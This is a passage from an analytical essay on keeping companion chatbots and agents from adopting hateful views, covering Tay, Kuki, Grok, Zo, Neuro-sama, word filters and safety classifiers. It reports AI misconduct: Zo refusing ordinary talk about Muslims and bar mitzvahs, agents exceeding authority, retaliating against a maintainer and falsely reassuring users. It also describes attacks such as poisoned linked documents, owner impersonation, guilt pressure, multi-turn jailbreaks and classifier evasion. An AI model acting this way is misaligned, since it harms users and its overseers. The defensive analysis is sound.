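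Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, describe how Microsoft built Tay. The company released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016, mainly as entertainment, with the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24. Its technology came from XiaoIce, a Microsoft companion chatbot with 20 million registered users, most of them in China. Both systems could store conversations, search them and use them to rank possible replies. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) also says Tay was designed to incorporate text from its users, but objects to calling this "learning". Microsoft itself promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, as Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*.

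Users soon turned the conversation to race and politics, and Tay began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic abuse and conspiracy theories. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 93,000 tweets.

Some of the offensive tweets from Microsoft's chatbot Tay required no learning. According to Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, Tay absorbed new information immediately, but it also had a "repeat after me" function that let users dictate a tweet word for word. flyingpenguin's blog post *Repeat After Me* argues that this function explains most of the scandal. It quotes The Verge, which searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written.

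Copying doesn't explain everything Tay said. The Guardian found a long and fairly dull conversation in which a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay brought up Hitler in its answer without being asked to. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether that answer came from text stored from other users that day, from Tay's original training material, or from a combination of the two.

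Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised two days after Tay's launch, and the company blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability in the chatbot. Microsoft admitted a "critical oversight" but, as *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) pointed out, did not say what it was. If the oversight was the repeat function, removing that feature would have prevented many of the worst tweets, but if it was the immediate absorption of users' text, Tay needed a different design.

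### Approval before anything is kept

Mitsuku, a companion chatbot later renamed Kuki, faced similar users but had a different rule for what it could learn from them. Lauren Kunze, chief executive of Pandorabots, the chatbot-building platform Mitsuku runs on, told Quartz that the bots can remember details within an individual conversation, but that a human supervisor must approve anything taught to them before they retain it for all conversations. She said that users of the message board 4chan had organised several attempts to corrupt Mitsuku and had failed.

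ICONIQ's *About Kuki’s Design and Technical Implementation*, a page by the Pandorabots subsidiary that owns the bot, describes the same rule. Kuki can learn details from a user locally, but it learns nothing globally without a supervisor's approval. A user could presumably still teach Kuki something vile and hear it repeated, but the next user would not hear it. The rule therefore addresses the third row of the table above but not the first two.

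Both accounts come from the company, and the approval rule is not the only difference between Kuki and Tay. Kuki's developers wrote its replies by hand, in a scripting language that selects a reply based on what the user types. ICONIQ reports millions of vetted replies. A bot with a fixed stock of sentences is hard to corrupt whatever its policy on learning, so we can't tell from Kuki's record how well approval alone would protect a model that composes new sentences. Still, the rule addresses the weakness in Tay's design. It also scales well, because the supervisor reviews only the few things that someone proposes to keep for all users. No team could review the more than a billion messages Kuki has exchanged.

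### Agents that can edit their own memory

Current language models don't learn from their users the way Tay was supposed to, so lasting influence now comes mostly through stored text. Some agents can rewrite that text themselves, including the description of their own character.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when other people talk to such agents. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of agents fail. The agents were assistants rather than companions, and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source system that connects a model to messaging services, tools and files. Separate files hold the agent's persona, its operating instructions, a profile of its owner and its long-term memory. OpenClaw places the persona, instructions and profile in the context at every turn, and the agent can change any of these files during a conversation.

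The most revealing case involved Ash, an agent running on the model Kimi K2.5 that helped manage a Discord server. A researcher who was not its owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the document was on an outside site where the researcher could still edit it. The researcher later added rules that called for harmful behaviour on certain days, and Ash followed them when reminded to check the constitution. It tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and sent emails without authorisation. It also gave the link to another agent, which had not asked for it.

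Ash was persuaded only once, while everyone was friendly and the document was harmless. After that, the researcher could change Ash's behaviour without further argument. A check of the memory file would probably have missed the problem, because the file contained the same link before and after the harmful edits.

In another case, a researcher pretended to be Ash's owner. In a channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed the deception because the account's permanent ID did not match. In a new private channel, Ash could not see the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded there, and it accepted the impostor. At the impostor's request, it wiped or overwrote the files that held its memory, character and records of people it had dealt with, took a new name and gave the impostor administrative access. A companion chatbot could lose its whole personality this way, including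 any limits in its character file.

Guilt also worked on Ash. It had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them complained. He dismissed each remedy as inadequate and demanded a bigger one. Ash removed names and research descriptions from its memory, then agreed to leave the server and stop answering other people. It refused to delete its memory file completely, and the episode ended when its owner told it to stay. Because the complaint was genuine, the demands were harder to recognise as manipulation. The pressure pushed Ash towards silence, so a user who can rewrite an agent's memory may be able to make it useless as well as hateful.

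Shapira and colleagues report case studies rather than failure rates, and these three cases all involve the same agent. The agents in the study had unusually broad permissions. They also resisted some cruder attacks, including instructions hidden in images and fake system messages, and several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. None of the three cases involved a hateful ideology, but a doctrine would enter the files by the same route as a rule about special days, and the agent would reread it in every later session.

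OpenClaw encourages agents to revise their own characters. Its default character file, quoted in Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." Shambaugh helps maintain a widely used software library, and an OpenClaw agent published an attack on him after he rejected its code. Before the agent's operator came forward, Shambaugh thought that either the operator had asked for the attack or written a tendency to retaliate into the character file, or the agent had developed that tendency through its own edits. When both the owner and the agent can edit the file and nobody publishes a record of the changes, an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

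### Grok, its users and its operator

The same difficulty arose on a much larger scale in July 2025 with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic claims, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk wrote that it had been "too eager to please" and that users had manipulated it. Kreuder (2025), in *Grok, Is This True?*, found this explanation hard to reconcile with what the company had done a few days earlier.

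xAI had just changed Grok's general instructions, which it publishes. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views, provided they were substantiated. An operator can make such a change very quickly, since it involves no retraining, and it affects every conversation at once.

xAI's first statement, in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), dealt with removal and prevention. The company was deleting the posts and had taken steps to ban hate speech before Grok posted it. A fuller statement came at the end of the week. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update containing "deprecated code" that had made Grok susceptible to existing posts by X users, including extremist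 ones.

Willison (2025) reproduced the technical part of that statement. xAI had run ablations, tests in which engineers remove parts of a system to see what changes, and traced the behaviour to three lines of instructions. In them, xAI told Grok to speak plainly without fear of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and to write engaging, humanlike replies. xAI said the three lines together led Grok to set aside its core values in order to engage the user, and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in the thread, including hate speech.

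If that is right, Musk's explanation and his critics' are both partly true. Users supplied the hateful material, and the operator instructed Grok to match it. In the notation used earlier, the persona text *p* included an instruction to imitate the history *h* and the new message *u*. A user needs far less persistence with such an agent, because it treats hostility in the thread as a style to copy.

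The lines xAI blamed were not the ones Fortune had reported, although one of them has a similar theme. This less embarrassing explanation attributed the fault to old code rather than to the change outsiders had noticed. xAI did not publish failure rates, so nobody else could check how much each line contributed. Czopek (2025) concluded in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it draws on had all probably played a part.

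Removing lines of instructions tests only the operator's influence. To separate it from the users' influence, xAI would need to test both the old and the new instructions on both neutral and hostile threads. Hateful replies to neutral threads would suggest that the operator was responsible. Hateful replies to hostile threads under both sets of instructions would suggest a general weakness to user pressure. If hateful replies appeared only with the new instructions on hostile threads, the cause would be the combination, which is roughly what xAI described.

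Even a full list of instructions may not show all of the operator's influence. A week later, The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that xAI had acknowledged another problem. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on a subject, it sometimes inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk and searched for Musk's posts. xAI responded by changing the instructions again.

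Nothing in xAI's account suggests that Grok had retained anything users told it, although its case looked like Tay's and many people compared the two. The posts appeared in many threads because all the threads shared the same instructions, so deleting stored memories would have achieved nothing. Changing a few lines of the instructions could fix the problem for everyone.

### Limiting how far a view spreads and how long it lasts

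These cases suggest four defences: keeping a separate memory for each user, requiring approval before the agent retains new material, preventing users from changing the character file, and restoring the agent to a known state. Except for Pandorabots' approval rule, the case for these defences rests on how the failures happened, not on tests of the defences. None would have changed Seckin and colleagues' results, which arose within single conversations.

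Keeping a separate memory for each user stops one user's teaching from reaching anyone else. Someone who spends a month training a companion to use slurs then affects only their own conversations. Each memory has to be tied to a verified account, since the impostor fooled Ash with a display name. Shapira and colleagues recommend putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, though they note that this works only on platforms that provide one. Too much separation can also do harm, as Ash's failure in the private channel shows, so warnings about a user should carry over from one conversation to the next. Separate memory can't protect a group chat, where everyone's words enter the same context.

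Separation doesn't protect users from what they have taught the agent themselves. Someone in despair may train a companion to confirm that despair every evening. Requiring approval before the agent saves a memory could help, but people can't review every user's private memories, and most users would not want them to. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent save ordinary facts, such as the name of a user's sister, and to require approval for entries about the agent's own opinions, its rules or groups of people. These categories can overlap. "The user likes me to agree about immigrants" is a fact about the user, but saving it would carry the ideology into every later session. Approval also has to cover the contents of any linked document, and an outside document that can change after approval should not count as approved.

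Users should not be able to edit the character file, and neither should the agent while it is talking to them. Ash's impostor changed the files by asking Ash, who had permission to edit them. This restriction stops the character from developing, though OpenClaw's designers evidently wanted it to develop and many companion users may value that too. An operator could let the relationship develop in the user's memory store while keeping the character's values and limits in a file that only staff can edit. Those limits must also apply when the agent writes about itself, as shown by Lita, the Slack companion described earlier, whose designers left the persona text out of that step.

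Locking a file keeps users from changing it but doesn't protect against bad instructions from the operator. Grok's users had no access to its instructions, and the instructions themselves were the problem. Operators should test each change against hostile threads before release and keep a dated record of who changed what. Shambaugh could also have learned from such a record where his attacker's character came from.

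To restore an agent to its last good version, the operator needs dated copies of its memory and character files. The operator must also end any conversations still running. When Ash removed names from its memory files, the names remained in the context of the current session, so its assurance that the record was gone was misleading. Taking an agent offline temporarily does not restore it. A week after Tay's shutdown, Microsoft accidentally put it back on Twitter during testing, and it posted about smoking cannabis before getting stuck in a loop.

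Restoring an old copy of the agent's memory erases everything saved since, including memories unrelated to the attack. This can be a real loss for users who are attached to a companion. If the system records which conversation produced each memory, the operator can delete only the entries that came from the attack.

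## Word lists and banned topics

Separate memories and locked character files limit how long a hateful view lasts, but they don't stop an agent from voicing one during a conversation. The simplest guardrail against that is a word list. The operator lists terms to avoid, and software checks each message for them without using the language model. If it finds one, it discards the message or sends a canned reply.

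*Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes wordfilter, a free list of blocked terms for people who build Twitter bots. It matches fragments of words, so one entry can catch every variant of a slur, along with any innocent word that contains the same fragment. Its creator, Darius Kazemi, said he was willing to lose words like "homogenous" and "Pakistan" so that fewer slurs got through. A bot that tweets jokes loses little this way, but a companion with the same list could not talk to a Pakistani user about their home country.

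Matching only whole words would fix that problem but not the larger one. A word list contains no information about who is speaking, what they think of the subject, or why they mention it. Someone who insults a person with a slur and someone who reports being called it type the same word. A Holocaust denier and a pupil with history homework both use the word "Holocaust". Quartz gives the example of "We're all Jews here" and "They're all Jews here", which differ only in a pronoun, a difference that even people can misjudge.

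### Zo

Microsoft launched Zo, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, in December 2016, nine months after it shut down Tay. It withdrew Zo in stages during 2019. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reports that at launch Zo brushed off questions about Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Brexit and Black Lives Matter. After refusing to discuss politics four times, Zo suggested talking about who invented the first pickle.

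Refusing to discuss Brexit does a teenager no great harm, but Zo's ban went much further. A Quartz writer talked to Zo on and off for more than a year. Zo sympathised when she wrote "I get bullied sometimes" and asked what had happened, but when she wrote that she got bullied for being Muslim, it said it had no interest in chatting about religion. Zo also used a stock reply telling her to stop talking about politics, which she had not mentioned.

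The same happened with Jewish life. When a user said that a song had played at a bar mitzvah, Zo brushed them off condescendingly, but it gave a casual, friendly answer to a remark about having church on Sunday. For much of that time, Zo also reacted badly to the names of Iraq and Iran, even in a greeting. If a user kept raising one of these ordinary subjects, Zo resorted to hard disengagement and left the chat, once with the words "like im better than u bye".

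Microsoft told Quartz that it was using "checks and balances to protect [Zo] from exploitation" and had designed the chatbot to guide users towards topics it could handle better. The company declined to explain the bar mitzvah example. Shortly after Quartz got in touch, Zo began responding more mildly to some terms. When a user mentioned Jews or Arabs, it tried to change the subject, but it still eventually left the conversation. Its responses to the other triggers did not change.

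These examples come from one journalist, who gave no counts. But the paired sentences are better evidence than most anecdotes, because changing a few words turned the reply from sympathy to dismissal. Microsoft said that Zo combined machine learning, rules and live human input, but never published the mechanism, so the word list is inferred from how Zo behaved. The inference is fairly safe, since Quartz found that a flagged term shut down the conversation in the same way whatever the context.

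Even with the ban, Zo still made offensive remarks. In 2017, a BuzzFeed News reporter asked Zo about healthcare, and in its fourth message the bot called the Quran "very violent". It also offered an opinion on the capture of Osama bin Laden after a message containing only his name. Microsoft called such replies rare and said it had taken action. The Quran remark suggests that the filter mainly checked what users wrote, since the reporter's question probably contained no banned term and a filter on Zo's own replies should have caught the word "Quran".

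Microsoft objected that these answers wouldn't encourage anyone to keep talking to the bot. The canned refusals had the same defect, and a user who had just mentioned being bullied was much more likely to be hurt by one.

### Neuro-sama

Zo's filters protected a fairly weak chatbot. Neuro-sama is a storytelling agent built on a large language model, with a synthetic voice and an anime avatar. It plays games and chats with thousands of viewers on Twitch, who supply much of the show's content. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) describes a viewer paying to ask what Neuro-sama remembered about them, which led to a new segment where it claimed to remember viewers' birthdays. Trolls can steer the show in the same way.

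On 28 December 2022, less than two weeks after its debut as a talking streamer, Neuro-sama answered a question about the Holocaust by saying it wasn't sure it believed in it. Twitch's rules prohibit denying a genocide (Anime News Network, 2023). Its creator, a programmer known as Vedal, explained in Kotaku's *AI-Controlled VTuber Streams Games On Twitch, Denies Holocaust* (2023) that Neuro-sama tries to make witty remarks about whatever the chat says. By then, it would no longer talk about the Holocaust at all. Vedal had also strengthened its filters, selected its training data by hand, and found people to moderate the chat and check everything Neuro-sama said.

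Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks anyway, on 11 January 2023, for "hateful conduct". Kotaku could not determine which remark was responsible (*AI VTuber Banned for Hateful Conduct, Now Undistinguishable From Real Twitch Stars*, 2023), but many people assumed it was the one about the Holocaust. If so, the new filter came too late to prevent the suspension, and we can't use the suspension to judge how well the filter worked.

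Vedal's ban on the subject blocked the right answer as well as the wrong one. The viewer's question was fine, and one true sentence would have answered it. The ban was still reasonable for a comedy act that improvises in public and can lose its channel over one line. It would be a poor choice for a companion chatbot whose user wants to talk about a grandmother who survived the camps.

Filtering takes something away even from a comedy act like Neuro-sama, which Kotaku thought many viewers watched to see go off script. Hu and Freeman (2026), in *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, found support for this in 1,891 comments on a fan channel, where people valued the agent's personality and autonomy. The commenters also worried about its training data and about how anyone could moderate it in real time. Fans who comment are more enthusiastic than the average viewer, so the study doesn't show how much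 filtering a general audience would tolerate.

When Neuro-sama's filter blocks a line, the agent says "filtered" instead, a detail worth copying because it lets the audience know that a rule has intervened. Annenberg School for Communication's *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?* summarises a study of 15 months of streams, in which Wanyan Wu and Jessa Lingel concluded that openness about the agent's workings and limits is part of its appeal. A visible filter fits that finding, though they did not test reactions to the filter itself. Microsoft, by contrast, had written Zo's refusals in the voice of a scornful teenager, so users could easily think the character was giving her opinion of them.

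### Measuring Twitch's chat filter

Neither Microsoft nor Vedal published error rates. The best measurements come from an audit of AutoMod, the tool Twitch offers streamers for screening viewers' messages. AutoMod uses machine learning, and Twitch appears to run a blocklist in front of it, so the audit did not test a word list alone. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues set up private streams and sent more than 107,000 comments from four collections of hateful and harmless text, with the relevant filters set to maximum.

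| Collection | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC, social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate, written to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen, machine-written hate, mostly without slurs | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, posts with indirect hate | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, the filter was as likely to block a non-hateful message as a hateful one. DynaHate is deliberately hard, but persistent users also try to fool the filter.

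Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the ordinary names of groups with slurs. AutoMod then caught all of them. The original messages were just as contemptuous, so the slurs were what triggered the filter.

The researchers also tested whether AutoMod blocks harmless speech. Twitch's rules allow sensitive words when they are used in an empowering way, so the researchers had GPT-4o write harmless or educational sentences built around 20 such terms. AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of them at its middle setting and 98.5 percent at maximum. It blocked a sentence saying that all LGBTQ people should live freely, but allowed one calling for trans students to have a separate class so that the writer would not feel "grossed out". The 89.5 percent is a worst case because every sentence contained a word likely to trigger the filter, so the table's third column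 is a better guide to ordinary chat.

Raising the filter from the middle to the maximum setting increased the share of hateful messages it caught in the Implicit Hate Corpus only from 6.31 to 6.42 percent, but it increased the share of sentences wrongly blocked in the other test by nine percentage points. An operator who chooses the strictest setting after an embarrassing incident may therefore block more harmless messages with almost no gain in protection.

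AutoMod also checked each message separately. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages sent alone, and the same 35 when the researchers mixed them with 100 harmless ones. Checking messages separately leaves it open to the gradual requests described earlier.

### Which groups the filters block

Word bans wrongly block some groups more than others. Zo's Christian users, for example, could talk about church. Jewish teenagers are more likely than most to mention a bar mitzvah, and Muslim teenagers are more likely to mention being Muslim, so a ban on those words mainly silences the people it is supposed to protect.

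Newer systems have the same weakness. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. These services use trained classifiers (covered in the next section), which had often learned to treat a group's name as a sign of hate. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so at least 185 harmless texts must have been flagged. Some of the texts were machine-written, so the rate for real messages may differ. The researchers also found that the services too often blocked reclaimed slurs and replies that challenge hate speech.

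Word lists also protect some groups more than others. Some messages in the Twitch audit disappeared before they reached AutoMod, apparently because of Twitch's blocklist, and the racial slur against Black people was by far the most common term in them. With AutoMod's filter for race, ethnicity and religion switched off, the blocklist accounted for 37.4 percent of the anti-Black messages that Twitch caught, compared with 6.1 percent of the anti-Jewish messages and 8.6 percent of the anti-Muslim ones. How well a list protects a group depends on whether its author included the slurs used against that group, and on how often hateful messages about the group contain slurs.

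### Whether agents should talk about race at all

Schlesinger and colleagues argue that word lists have a more basic problem than their error rates, because racism is not contained in particular words and deleting the words leaves it in place. They quote the writer Gloria Naylor, who recalled how people in her grandmother's living room took a slur that white people used and gave it their own meanings. Racist talk is only a small part of talk about race, which also includes history, music, dialect and what parents tell their children, so a bot that avoids the whole subject treats ordinary parts of many people's lives as offensive.

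In their own chat with Zo, they told it about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music. When they later asked, with a typo, what it thought of the group, Zo answered with "Choctaw", the name of a people from the south-eastern United States. It had apparently treated indigenous names as interchangeable. A word list wouldn't have blocked this insulting reply, because it contained no word that anyone would ban.

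They proposed training bots on many kinds of conversation about race, giving them more context, and building neural networks that people can adjust. Language models now provide much of this, though not quite as proposed. A modern model has been trained on most of these kinds of conversation, it has the whole exchange in its context, and an operator can adjust it by rewriting its instructions.

Shukla and colleagues partly tested whether that is enough. They gave seven open language models Twitch's written guidelines and asked them to judge 10,000 messages, half of them hateful. The models caught between 72 and 86 percent of the hateful messages, compared with 24 percent for AutoMod, so they were far better at recognising hate that contains no slur. By a calculation from the published scores, they also wrongly flagged roughly a fifth to a third of the harmless messages, at least as many as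 AutoMod did. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and some are very small, so current ones probably do better.

The argument against blocking whole subjects is probably stronger now because models have improved. In 2018, a ban on discussing religion often stopped Zo from giving a bad answer. The same ban today would keep messages from reaching a model that could probably answer them well.

### Where a word list still works

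A word list gives the same result on a user's hundredth attempt as on the first, because it checks each message without regard to earlier ones. This is an advantage over a language model, which persistent users can wear down. A list is also fast and cheap to run, which matters on a live stream. Users can still evade it by changing how they spell words. In the Twitch audit, small spelling changes to sensitive terms cut AutoMod's detection rate from 100 percent to as little as 4 percent, although it recognised nearly all the altered forms of the most notorious slurs. These results favour a short list whose spelling variants someone keeps up to date.

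A word list should contain only terms with no innocent use. Even slurs can fail this condition, since people reclaim them and victims repeat them. The condition is much easier to meet for the agent's replies than for the user's messages. A companion almost never needs to say a racial slur, but a user may need to say which one a classmate shouted. Operators should therefore apply the list to the agent's replies before they are sent, and check users' messages with a system that considers the whole sentence. A storytelling agent would lose some realism in historical fiction, which most operators could accept. The names of religions, countries and peoples have innocent uses in both replies and messages, so they don't belong on the list.

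When the list blocks something, the chatbot should say so plainly and leave the subject open. A companion could explain that it won't repeat the word but would like to hear what happened. This reply is one sentence longer than Zo's brush-off, but it doesn't imply that the user's religion is the problem.

Operators can check for unequal blocking before release by changing only the group in a harmless sentence and comparing the results. Hartmann and colleagues built 34 pairs of such sentences for their audit. Microsoft could have found Zo's problem with a single pair, by telling the chatbot about a bar mitzvah and then about a confirmation.

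## Classifiers that read a message, a reply or a whole conversation

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples what counts as harmful and, unlike a word list, takes the whole sentence into account. It gives each text a score, usually an estimate of how likely it is to be harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software acts on anything that scores above it. Some developers skip the training and instruct a general language model to label each text.

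At a given threshold, a classifier's detection rate is the share of harmful texts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

| Placement | What it receives | What it returns | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On input | The user's message, sometimes with earlier turns | A label or score before the model replies | Requests that look harmless until the model answers them | One check and a short delay per message |
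| On output | The agent's reply | A label or score that can stop the reply | Replies whose meaning depends on the question | Repeated checks as the model writes, or a wait until it finishes |
| On the conversation | Messages and replies together | A score for the exchange or for everything so far | Harm outside its categories, and pressure spread over separate sessions | The most text to process at each turn |

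### Checking the user's message

In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) tested an input classifier against users who keep pushing after a refusal. They turned 466 risky medical questions into four-turn conversations. GPT-4o-mini played the user and could see the chatbot's replies and choose its own tactics, such as claiming an emergency or medical training. With GPT-4.1-mini as the chatbot, the share of unsafe replies rose from 34.8 percent at the first turn to 77.7 percent at the second and 78.8 percent at the fourth. For questions about discrimination against patients, the category closest to hateful talk, the share rose from 34.1 to 89.0 percent.

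A fixed script of urgency, false authority and emotional pressure reached a success rate of only 58.6 percent by the fourth turn. Rewording the script to fit each reply raised the rate only to 59.7 percent, so the attacker's freedom to choose a tactic mattered more than the wording.

For the defence, Sheoran and Hao instructed another copy of GPT-4.1-mini to sort each message into one of five harmful categories or a harmless one. If it chose a harmful category, the software blocked nothing but put a tag in front of the message, stating the category and how the chatbot should behave. With the tags, unsafe replies at the fourth turn fell from 78.8 to 26.6 percent. The second turn remained a weak point, with 46.1 percent of replies unsafe.

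The tags worked even though the classifier became much less accurate in later turns. It chose the right category for 95.5 percent of messages at the first turn but only 48.5 percent at the fourth. Nearly all the later mistakes confused one harmful category with another, so the tags still made the chatbot cautious. The classifier labelled just 1.5 percent of fourth-turn messages harmless.

The classifier also flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts. A version that used Claude Sonnet flagged 16, and missed 0.86 percent of the harmful questions, compared with 5.4 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, so ordinary patients would trigger fewer false alarms. Sheoran and Hao therefore overstate the problem when they conclude that a deployed system would wrongly flag nearly half of clearly safe patient questions. Companion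 users may trigger more false alarms than patients do, since people exaggerate with friends, for example by saying they could murder their brother.

A false alarm in this design adds a tag and leaves the conversation open, so the chatbot can still answer, though it may do so more cautiously than necessary.

### Checking the agent's reply

An output classifier can catch a bad reply whatever tactic produced it. It can also keep that reply out of the context, where it would make another bad reply more likely.

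*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIELD, a general language model given written instructions to supervise companion agents. SHIELD receives the user's message and the companion's reply, and returns either a note that no intervention is needed or a warning to display. It checks for five problems: encouraging over-attachment, crossing boundaries, taking part in abusive role-play, manipulating the user into staying, and discouraging human relationships.

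The researchers put 100 test prompts to five models, and a psychotherapist on the team labelled the 498 usable conversations. The therapist judged 64 of the replies inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of those (59.4 percent). It also wrongly flagged 22 of 433 appropriate replies (5.1 percent), so about 63 percent of its flags were correct.

Ben-Zion and colleagues report that SHIELD cut inappropriate content from 12.9 to 5.2 percent, but the lower figure is calculated as if every flagged reply were fixed. A user who sees a warning beside a manipulative message has still read it. Each test was also a single exchange, so the results provide little evidence about pressure that builds over weeks.

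Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety classifier, flagged none of the 64 inappropriate replies when it was used as the supervisor. SHIELD caught 59.4 percent when its instructions defined the five problems, but only 29.7 percent when they just named them. An operator can't assume that a general safety filter will catch a companion's replies that make users feel guilty for leaving.

SHIELD's definition of abusive role-play covers simulated violence, coercion and illegal activity, which would include much crime fiction. A storytelling agent would need a narrower definition, which its operator could easily write because the whole supervisor is a set of instructions. The extra model call would still slow down every reply.

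### Checking the message and reply together

Anthropic's first design intended for production used separate input and output classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the design raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. It also required 23.7 percent more computation, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

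In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of attack that could get past this pair of classifiers. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful question through harmless text, so the input classifier didn't block it. Others got the model to answer in riddles or code words, which the output classifier couldn't interpret without the question.

They therefore built an exchange classifier, which repeatedly checks the reply against the conversation that led to it as the model writes. On its own, this needed about 50 percent more computing than the old pair. To reduce that, they put a linear probe in front of it. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Since the model computes these anyway, the probe adds almost no work. It sent about 5.5 percent of traffic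 to a larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores. The final version needed only 3.5 percent as much extra computing as the old pair.

Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system and found one serious weakness. Cunningham and colleagues define a serious weakness as an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One weakness is too few for a precise rate, but across all three systems that checked the exchange, testers found 8 in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. That is less than half the rate, although the rules and questions changed somewhat between rounds.

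In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38 percent for the earlier system, but the fairer comparison is with the 0.073 percent they list for their own version of the earlier pair of classifiers. Refusals therefore fell modestly, while computing costs fell far more. The true false-positive rate is probably a little below 0.05 percent, because some of the flagged queries must have been real attacks.

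A companion operator shouldn't expect to match it. Few people chat about nerve agents, but many talk about religion, race, sex and death, so a classifier for hate speech or self-harm has far more borderline cases to judge. A company that rents its model and has no access to the activations also can't use probes.

### Small error rates in long chats

Even a low false-positive rate adds up when users talk to a companion for hundreds of turns. If a classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless turns, and each error is independent of the others, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* turns is

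1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 0.5 percent and one flag closes the chat, the classifier wrongly closes 18 percent of harmless 40-turn chats and 63 percent of harmless 200-turn chats. At Anthropic's 0.05 percent, the figures would be about 2 and 10 percent. At SHIELD's 5.1 percent, about 88 percent of harmless 40-turn chats would contain at least one mistaken warning, although its test prompts were harder than ordinary conversation.

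In practice, the errors aren't independent. A classifier that misclassifies one remark about being Muslim will probably misclassify the next one too, so false flags affect fewer chats than the formula predicts. But the people affected lose their chats repeatedly, as Zo's Muslim and Jewish users did.

Rare attacks cause a separate problem. In another illustrative example, 1 turn in 1,000 is malicious, and the classifier catches 95 percent of malicious turns and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million turns:

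- 1,000 are malicious, and the classifier flags 950 of them.
- 999,000 are harmless, and it flags 4,995 of them.

Only 950 of the 5,945 flags, or about 16 percent, are right. Most are mistakes because harmless turns far outnumber malicious ones, even though the classifier is fairly accurate by most standards. The share of SHIELD's flags that were right, 63 percent, also depends on how common inappropriate replies are. They made up nearly 13 percent of the replies in its test. If only 1 reply in 1,000 were inappropriate, about 1 percent of its flags would be right.

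A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a user, so a small, reversible response makes more sense than closing the chat. Flags from Anthropic's probe, for example, only trigger a closer check.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is another example. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, classifiers screened every prompt for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and the system either refused a flagged prompt or passed it to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious and that they would sometimes flag benign requests. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported an update that sent about 85 percent fewer biology questions to the weaker model in its tests. Until then, a user whose question about a lab result was passed to the weaker model got a less capable answer,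 but that is a much smaller loss than a closed conversation. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company had begun to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, so some false positives depend on policy as much as on accuracy.

### A risk score that can fall again

A running score can pick up pressure that no single message reveals:

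*s*(*t*) = λ·*s*(*t* − 1) + *r*(*t*)

Here *r*(*t*) is the risk of turn *t* on a scale from 0 to 1, *s*(*t*) is the running score, and λ is the share of the old score that carries over to the next turn. Only the current turn counts if λ is 0, and the score never falls if λ is 1.

The table shows an example conversation with λ set to 0.8 and an alert threshold of 1.5. The user makes a mildly risky request (0.4) in each of the first seven turns and then talks about something harmless (0).

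| Turn | Risk of this turn | Running score | Alert based on the score | Permanent flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | Off | Off |
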